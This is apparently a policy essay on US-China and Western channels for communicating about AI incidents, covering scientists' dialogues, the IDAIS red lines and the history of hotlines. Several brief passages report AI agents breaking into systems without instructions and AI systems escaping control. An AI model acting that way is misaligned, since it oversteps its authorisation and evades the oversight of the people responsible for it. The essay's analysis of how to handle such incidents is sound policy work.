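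Mistrust also produces some of the bureaucracy. The US government put BAAI on the Entity List out of concern about the Chinese military, and now even a harmless technical exchange with it needs legal advice. Chinese researchers say they need access to a system to assess its safety, which Americans can easily interpret as a request for their technology. Naming a counterpart on each side would not fix any of this, but it would at least show whether a refusal came from a government that was unwilling to help or an office that was unable to.

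### Who would answer today

The official route currently runs through trade negotiators. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposed notifications would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent met in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's trade talks with the United States. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

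A Chinese alert to Washington would therefore probably reach the Treasury first. The Treasury would need CAISI, which has the staff and the contacts at American companies, to examine the model's behaviour. It would need the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian systems, to examine traces on computer networks. If the alert concerned a closed American model, someone would also have to persuade the developer to open its records. This arrangement is clumsy but manageable, because most of these offices already work together under the June order.

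An American alert to Beijing would have to pass through more offices. He Lifeng's officials could receive it, but they do not regulate AI. CNCERT could look for traces on Chinese networks, the Shanghai laboratory could rerun the model, and the cyberspace administration could press the developer for its records. There is no public sign that anyone has told these three bodies to act together on a foreign request, and He Lifeng would probably need other senior leaders' support to make them do so. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the cyberspace system and might be able to speed up the response, though foreigners rarely deal with him.

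A planned exchange could improve this before an incident happens. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments intend to share best practice on evaluating and testing advanced models. CAISI would be the natural American participant, and Beijing would have to decide whom to send. If it sent people from the Shanghai laboratory and someone from CNCERT or the cyberspace administration, the Americans would meet both the testers and the officials they would need in a crisis.

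Until then, an American tester in a hurry might do better to write directly to Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai laboratory, or to Zeng Yi in Beijing. They could probably say whether the model's behaviour looked familiar, but could not make its developer hand over logs.

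## What unofficial meetings of scientists can do

Zhou Bowen or Zeng Yi would be more likely to answer an American tester they had already met. Chinese and Western AI experts often get to know each other at unofficial talks. Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. Track 2 talks are between outside experts, often including former officials. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and outside experts. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West.

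### How the talks work

A think tank, university or charity usually invites the experts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical Track 2 meeting, a four-day discussion of the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials and people from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record, then wrote recommendations for both governments. Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society took part in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026, whose agenda included AI and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

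Much of the money for these meetings comes from Western foundations. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best-known series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. Good Ventures lists two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months. These sums are small for meetings that might matter in an international crisis, and a foundation could lose interest and stop funding them.

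Many meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, also recommends making sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise a scientist who hears a colleague argue for caution may feel deceived when the colleague's company does the opposite.

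Results reach officials through published statements, private briefings and personal contacts. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former official, has spent seven years in Track 2 talks with China. He says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government seldom have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". Outside experts can do this work and suggest ideas, he says, while governments keep "total deniability" and can ignore whatever they dislike.

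The experts met often in 2026. In March the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua, and in April IDAIS met in London. In the summer Edelman and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua appeared together at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described a network of such talks at think tanks and universities.

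### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started IDAIS in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Each of its five meetings has produced a statement that the participants signed as individuals. The statements repeatedly discuss red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do.

| Meeting | On red lines | On emergencies |
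|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Crossing a line should trigger immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies | Governments should track AI incidents |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Five specific lines | Governments should be able to stop the spread of dangerous models |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Developers should show national authorities that their systems will not cross the lines | Incident reporting, tripwires and a global contingency plan |
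| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate | Monitoring before and after release |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Levels of cyber ability that trigger testing and delay release | Sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders |

The Oxford shutdown proposal in IDAIS (2023) would work for a closed model on a company's own machines but not for an open-weight one. The London signatories recognised the problem and recommended delaying some open-weight releases.

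IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the five Beijing lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should it be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how close it is to the other four lines. The scientists left much of the work for later. For example, models broke into real systems without instructions in the 2026 incidents, but the statement has no test for whether a model that can do this could also cause serious losses.

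The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the most useful one for incidents. In it, the scientists asked every state to create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would prepare a global contingency plan together, and an international body would bring them into regular contact. The scientists also wanted research into how states could check each other's safety claims. They did not settle who would examine the evidence after a cross-border incident, or what each side would have to hand over.

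By the London meeting, the scientists had a more immediate worry: they predicted that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had previously had. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese, and the central recommendation differs slightly between them. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which the US government could do alone, while in the official Chinese translation they should commit to working together on prevention.

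In China, the scientists took their proposals directly to senior officials and company executives. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes meetings with both groups after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. It says the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' own account and doesn't name the officials. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues mention no separate meeting with the American government.

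### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have concentrated on AI in national security. The idea for them came up at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the teams met in neutral countries. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the work.

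In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants from both sides describe how they made the talks productive. They published nothing for the first few years. Before early rounds, each team wrote memos on various subjects. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos on how AI systems fail were among the most valuable. He argued that if each country believes the other is ignoring such failures, both have a reason to rush their own systems into use. The memos showed each team that the other understood these risks.

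The teams also played crisis games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, and she deliberately left unclear whether the system was American or Chinese. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. This is good practice for a joint investigation because the players have to explain an accident before they know whose government it will embarrass. As described, though, the games were about decisions in a hypothetical crisis and did not require players to examine a log or rerun a model.

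A glossary followed in August 2024. For its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", the teams compared the definitions their own governments had published and did not try to write a common one. The nuclear powers' glossary, which encouraged the Tsinghua team, took about ten years, so this result after five is less meagre than it may look. The comparison could also help an investigator, who would want to know beforehand that the other side uses a word differently.

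Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, admit that the discussions up to 2024 went "haltingly" as relations between the United States and China worsened. Schneider complained of an imbalance, because the United States had published policies on military AI while participants were still waiting for Chinese equivalents. More recently, the discussions have moved closer to the subject of AI incidents. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* mentions a 2026 Brookings report that grew out of the talks and deals with a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors such as terrorists.

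### What the scientists have produced together

Chinese experts have also helped to write two broader documents. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and they had full control of the content. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) lists China among the supporting countries.

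The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept. In a crisis, officials could use it to settle basic points, such as the fact that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Because China backed the report, Beijing could hardly dismiss that point as an American excuse. But the report reviews existing research, so it would not cover an attack that had just happened.

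The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came from a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Its contributors included Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and, according to SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), the head of the Safe AI Forum. They divided the field into three kinds of research: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. The third includes monitoring systems and intervening when something goes wrong, so it covers some of the tools that incident investigators would need. The document lists research priorities but does not commit Chinese and Western laboratories to pursue them together.

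IDAIS produced statements, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue produced definitions, the safety report is a review, and the Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. None of these projects involved shared testing. Chinese and American scientists who have signed five statements together may still be unable to reproduce each other's scores, as the network's members were in their pilot.

### Did Track 2 lead to the nuclear statement?

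Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. People connected with the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue often present this agreement as the dialogue's main success. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* claims that five years of the talks laid the groundwork for the agreement, but does not explain how the idea reached either president.

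Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said only that the two teams had agreed on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the talks, credited the glossary, but the teams had reported their agreement on nuclear weapons in April 2024 and the glossary didn't come out until August.

The April report is the best evidence for the participants' account, because it shows that they had reached the principle seven months before the presidents did. There is also some testimony that Track 2 talks helped get AI onto the agenda, which is a more modest claim than that they supplied the agreement, and easier to believe. An interviewee told DefenseScoop (2024) that without such talks AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023, because the subject was so complicated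 that somebody had to "set the table" for officials.

There are other explanations for the agreement. The American government had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in such decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the question is why Beijing agreed when it did. Officials had also been talking directly. Concordia AI links the agreement to the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and ChinaTalk mentions an official working group on nuclear command and control that year. The promise was also easy to make, since neither side had to accept inspections or give up a weapon. Track 2 may still have contributed by helping to bring about the Geneva talks, but these explanations mean that less of the agreement needs to be credited to it.

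The dialogue's other agreements offer a rough test of whether agreement among experts leads to agreement between presidents. By April 2024 the two teams had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war and operate under human oversight. The presidents announced neither principle in Lima. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed on something close to the second in November 2026, more than two years later. Agreement among the experts was clearly not enough, though presidents did adopt one of the three principles quickly.

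Better evidence of influence would be a memo sending the experts' wording to the Chinese foreign ministry before Beijing changed its position, a negotiating draft that copied that wording, or testimony from an official with no connection to the dialogue that it had changed minds. Without such evidence, the most likely conclusion is that the talks made the agreement somewhat easier, and that Biden and Xi might well have reached it anyway. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly credits the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists with influence on several arms treaties. Pugwash won a Nobel Peace Prize, but its influence is just as hard to separate from that of the officials who negotiated the treaties.

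### Four uses in a crisis

The most immediate use of these groups would be knowing whom to call. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, signed the Venice statement, as did Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI institute, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. If one of Zhipu's GLM models had shut down the American hospital chain, Lam could write to Tang without first finding out which Chinese ministry was responsible. But people change jobs, and none of these groups is known to run an emergency desk. A Chinese scientist might also need permission to answer a foreign government's institute while that government suspected China of an attack.

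Scientists could also explain technical points to each other. A short call could solve a problem like the Japanese institute's trouble with its GLM-5.3 settings without revealing a secret. They could also inform their own officials. A Chinese scientist could tell Beijing that agents do sometimes break into systems nobody told them to attack, and cite the Medicare case.

Third, scientists can check claims informally. If CAISI announced that a Chinese open-weight model had a dangerous fault, a professor at Tsinghua could download the same weights, repeat the test and tell Chinese officials whether the finding was right. They would probably believe the professor more readily than CAISI. A Chinese scientist might also be able to tell Western institutes whether the developer had seen the fault before release, which the institutes cannot learn from the weights.

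Such a private confirmation is worth less if the scientist's government could easily have arranged it. In the invented example from earlier, the victim's government put the chance of an attack at 80%. Suppose a Chinese scientist would confirm that the developer had seen the fault before release 60% of the time after an accident and 20% of the time after an attack. After an attack, the scientist might confirm this because officials had told them to, or because the attackers had chosen a model with a known fault. The confirmation would lower the estimate to 0.16 ÷ 0.28, or about 57%. By comparison, a bare denial lowered it to 77%, and a fault that trusted experts had reproduced lowered it to 22%. The private confirmation might persuade a government to wait a day before retaliating, but it could not rule out an attack by the rival state.

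These groups are best suited to preparing methods in advance, because they meet between crises and can take their time. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide which abilities to test and how to run independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds that incident reporting and shared categories of risk are among the most feasible subjects for cooperation, because neither requires sharing sensitive details.

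In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI's account gives the participants' backgrounds but not their conclusions. A useful next step would be to give one of Schneider's mixed teams a real log from an AI agent, with the names removed, and a day to write a joint finding. The organisers would have to choose the log carefully, because *Topics for track IIs* warns that such talks can reveal abilities a government wants to keep confidential.

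Unofficial groups cannot fill the other gaps. No professor can make Moonshot AI or OpenAI hand over its logs, and participants who work for a developer would need their employer's consent. Unofficial groups also can't bind a government or promise that it won't retaliate. Edelman concedes that Track 2 can never claim more access than official talks have. An informal message could even do harm. If a Chinese scientist privately told an American colleague that the attack was "probably our mistake", officials in Washington might mistake a personal guess for an admission by Beijing. It would be safest for both scientists to report the conversation to their governments and leave any admission to the official channel.

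### Are the Chinese participants independent?

Critics can fairly object that many Chinese participants work for the state or depend on it. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work at the industry ministry's CAICT. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI, which have both sent people to IDAIS, as government-backed. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements. In a crisis, such participants might repeat the official line or stay silent.

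Chinese participants don't all express the same views in normal times. In the Brookings discussion, Lu Chuanying said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human thinking), while Xiao Qian described a fierce debate about it in China. The Chinese scientists who signed the Venice statement called for outside auditors with access to developers' staff, systems and records, which would be uncomfortable for companies in either country.

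The usual reply, that a scientist close to the government is useful because the government listens, is convincing for three of the four uses. A CAICT director is a better person to call than an independent scholar whom no ministry knows, and can explain a technical point to officials or get a prepared method adopted. For the fourth use, checking a claim, closeness to the state helps if the audience is in Beijing but is a weakness if it is in Washington, where only a Western expert who had seen the evidence could make up for it.

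The American side has the opposite problem. Kahl served under Biden, and Ryan Hass, who chairs the Brookings discussions, worked in the Obama White House. They understand how Washington works and can criticise the government freely, but neither belongs to the administration that would have to act on a message from Beijing. A warning passed between scientists might therefore reach a Chinese minister within hours but take much longer to get an answer from Washington.

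## Official warning channels between China and Western governments

Formal admissions and promises have to go through official channels, the newest of which is the US-China incident channel. Very little is public about how it will work, and in earlier crises Chinese officials sometimes did not answer American calls.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Under an agreement that Biden and Xi made in November 2023, the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Three weeks later, Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) urged diplomats to agree on practical measures quickly "if they want to be more than a talk shop", but the two governments did not hold a second round.

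The talks probably lapsed partly because China mainly wanted relief from export controls, which the Biden administration was tightening. Relations were also poor, and in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. Trump took office in January 2025, and the Americans who had arranged the Geneva meeting left the government.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued such talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument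 may help persuade Washington, but it would give Chinese officials who read it good reason to reveal as little as possible. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says they talked for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters. It also says that Greer had kept chip export controls, China's main concern in Geneva, off the agenda, so they could not take over the meeting. The Chinese came even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies twelve days earlier of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Bessent then told CNBC that he wanted protocols to give both sides a common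 understanding of the main risks. He named runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Trump played down expectations on the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, saying AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel shortly afterwards. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

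In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, and the two presidents met on 19 November.

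The Chinese and American accounts of the Shenzhen meeting were vague about AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), an official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, but does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). In a Fox interview the same day, he said both leaders supported safety rules, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (News Made Clear, 2026). Bessent reported the firmest result, a principle of human involvement in military decisions.

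It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place, or whether the channel is working yet. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. A week later, the Chinese news site Caixin still described it as due that month, in a picture caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The Korea Times had taken the planned exchange to mean the presidents' meeting. That meeting did take place, but the presidents are unlikely to have settled practical details such as who answers an alert at night. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

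### Two statements with different names

The governments announced the September agreement in separate statements. The American statement is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both statements.

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
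| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. The Chinese statement does not use it. Two months later, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

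The difference is harmless as long as American officials treat the two terms as synonyms. But researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. If a Kimi agent shut down a hospital, an official looking for a reason not to use the channel could say that the model was not superintelligent. A definition written before the first alert would prevent this argument.

The other differences come from what American officials have added since. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing models before release and human control over important decisions, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary listed neither. Beijing has not publicly committed to either subject, though it may have accepted them in private.

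### What a warning would involve

Neither statement defines an incident. Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. This would suit a case like the Medicare break-in, where the developer found out first, but it would work badly for open-weight models. If a criminal in Europe ran a Chinese model against an American hospital, American investigators would know before anyone in Beijing, and the developer might never have heard of the user. The victim's government would therefore need to use the channel too, and its message would sound more like an accusation than a warning.

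The threshold also determines how many alerts the channel would carry. CLTR, a British research organisation, counted 306 cases worldwide in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped control, according to Huxiu. If one in a hundred were serious enough to report, the channel would carry about three alerts a month. At one in ten, it would carry about one a day, and officials might stop reading them carefully. If the threshold let through only one alert every few years, neither side would have any practice in handling them.

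According to Huxiu, the two governments had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. China did not want the other side to set the threshold alone. This concern is reasonable, because a government that defines which incidents must be reported can exclude those that would embarrass it.

A case from spring 2026 shows how strong that temptation could be. Huxiu relays a CNN report, based on four sources, that an analyst in the US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

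This was an AI incident under any definition that includes near misses. To report it, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that American forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. It is hard to imagine any government volunteering this, though if the boarding had gone ahead, knowing about the mistake would have been very useful to Beijing. It is also unclear whether such a message would belong in the incident channel or on the military line that the planned memorandum is supposed to improve.

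Three other things are missing from the public record:

- **Staff.** Neither government has named any, and Huxiu found in September that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the line.
- **Reply time.** Bessent spoke of swift notification, but nobody has said how soon the other side must acknowledge an alert, or whether it has to reply at all.
- **Technical support.** Neither government has announced that CAISI, CNCERT or any other technical body will be attached to the channel.

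As announced so far, the channel provides only for notification. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent described would help prepare for the higher levels, but it covers methods, not access to evidence from a particular incident. Abiri objects that an alert helps only after something has gone wrong, and he wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

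### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. The hotlines have a poor record in public crises, although the best-known failure involved ordinary telephone calls.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not take his calls in the first hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. In 1998 the two countries had signed an agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, so their officers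 had some practice discussing such encounters.

After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, had complained in 2021 that the hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Americans used them.

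The balloon case also shows the limits of a call that does get through. The day before, China had said publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather research airship that had blown off course, but American officials did not believe it. They recovered and examined the wreckage, and in June the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States. That finding relied on evidence the Americans held and took nearly five months. A conversation between Austin and Wei might have calmed tempers, but it could hardly have established what the balloon's equipment had done.

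Ruhl mentions reports that the military line did help in 2020, when American officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack. The top American general, Mark Milley, reportedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Ruhl also warns that hotlines are hard to assess because most crisis communication is secret. Officials have a reason to complain publicly when a call goes unanswered, but a call that prevents a crisis may stay classified for decades. The public record therefore probably makes hotlines look less effective than they are.

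The closest precedent to the incident channel is a less well-known agreement from September 2015. Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for information and help over cyberattacks, with a hotline for requests that stalled. On paper, this went further than the incident channel because it included help with investigations. Ministers met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced the arrangement with a similar dialogue, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. A change of president and worsening relations were enough to make the channel fail.

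### Why the Soviet line worked better

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after both governments learned during the Cuban missile crisis how slow their messages were. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give his telegrams to a courier and, as Ruhl recounts, hope that the courier would not stop on the way. The Americans took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev.

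The new line carried text instead of speech, which gave translators time and left a written record. Operators tested it every hour. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help. Soviet commanders could otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention. The notification was sufficient because the Soviets mainly needed to know where the aircraft were going.

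In 1971, the superpowers also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, which might also require notice of major training runs and new military systems. However, the nuclear threshold was easier to define because both governments knew what a nuclear detonation was and only governments had the weapons.

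Chinese officials have had several reasons to see hotlines differently from American officials. Most dangerous encounters between Chinese and American forces happen close to China, and Beijing's preferred solution is for American forces to stay away. American analysts often say that Chinese officials compare safety rules for such encounters to a seat belt that makes a speeding driver feel safe enough to keep speeding. Silence can also be useful to China, because an American commander who does not know how China will react may be more careful.

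The way China makes decisions is another obstacle. A Chinese officer who answers an American call in the first hour of a crisis would be speaking before the leadership had agreed on a position, and could be punished for saying the wrong thing. Refusing contact is also an accepted way for China to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, including military contacts, talks on climate change and cooperation against drugs.

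China does not seem to oppose hotlines on principle. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for managing competition with the United States. China has also agreed to hotlines with Washington. Its officials seem to accept them as part of a good relationship, whereas Americans tend to want them most when relations are bad.

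### Would an AI alert go unanswered too?

There is a strong argument that the incident channel would fail in the same way. An American alert about a Chinese model would arrive when suspicion was highest, and the officials who received it would need approval from above before saying anything useful. Any explanation they gave might look like an admission of guilt. Because the channel grew out of trade talks, it could also end if those talks collapsed. The current trade truce expires in January 2027.

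One reply is that a technical line differs from a military one. An American general who calls Beijing is usually calling about something one of the two armed forces did on purpose or is about to do. An AI alert could be about an agent that nobody ordered to attack, or a criminal whom both governments want to stop. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who sees a shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe but thinks competition makes ambitious joint action very difficult.

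China does answer some technical messages. It notified American accident investigators on the day flight 5735 crashed. Since 2006 it has also received European alerts about dangerous consumer goods made in China, and Chinese authorities have traced some of the goods and reported back. These alerts are routine, and governments don't treat a faulty product as an attack.

In 2022 China suspended climate talks and drug enforcement cooperation to make a point about Taiwan, although both are civilian subjects with obvious shared interests. Those qualities alone may therefore not protect an AI line. It would be safest from suspension if China expected to receive useful warnings through it. China has good reason to want such warnings, because the strongest closed models are American and several of them broke into outside systems in 2026. To create that expectation, American officials would have to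 send some warnings that embarrass them.

The other reply is that regular use builds a habit of talking, which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need before they face an emergency. The Soviet line supports their argument, since operators tested it hourly and rules grew up around it. The 2001 collision shows the limits of such a habit, because Prueher's calls went unanswered despite three years of talks on maritime and air safety.

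Regular use of the line would also make silence stronger evidence of an attack. In the invented hospital example, the victim's government starts with an 80% estimate that the rival state ordered the attack. If officials in the rival capital seldom answer in any crisis, so that a call goes unanswered after 90% of attacks and 80% of accidents, silence raises the estimate only to 0.72 ÷ 0.88, or about 82%. If the two sides have used the line every week for years, and a call would go unanswered after half of all attacks but only 5% of accidents, silence raises the estimate to 0.40 ÷ 0.41, or about 98%. An innocent government would then have a much stronger reason to answer, but a broken connection or an absent official would also be far more dangerous.

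The incident channel is most likely to work when neither government suspects the other, such as when one discovers a fault in a widely used open-weight model. It is least likely to work when one side believes it is under attack, which is when a quick answer would matter most. Regular alerts about minor problems could make the channel more likely to work during a suspected attack, if both governments kept sending them through their next dispute over Taiwan or chips.

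### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. If a Chinese model shut down hospitals in Manchester or Rotterdam, the British or Dutch government would have to use ordinary diplomacy, ask the Americans to pass on a message, or look for another contact.

Talks about AI between China and Western governments other than the United States have mostly concerned policy. The European Union has a high-level digital dialogue with China, whose second round, in Beijing in September 2023, covered AI, data rules and the safety of products sold online. Singapore and China began a digital policy dialogue in June 2024 that includes the governance of AI. British and Chinese officials have met at gatherings such as the Bletchley summit. Ministers and senior officials can agree on principles at such meetings, but the meetings were not set up to carry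 urgent warnings, and months or years can pass between rounds.

The teams that respond to computer attacks have more practical contacts. China's team, CNCERT, belongs to a regional group called APCERT, as do teams from Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia. All four countries are also members of the network of AI institutes. APCERT's teams hold a yearly drill in which they practise passing on technical details of a simulated attack. CNCERT also belongs to FIRST, a worldwide association that includes British and other European teams.

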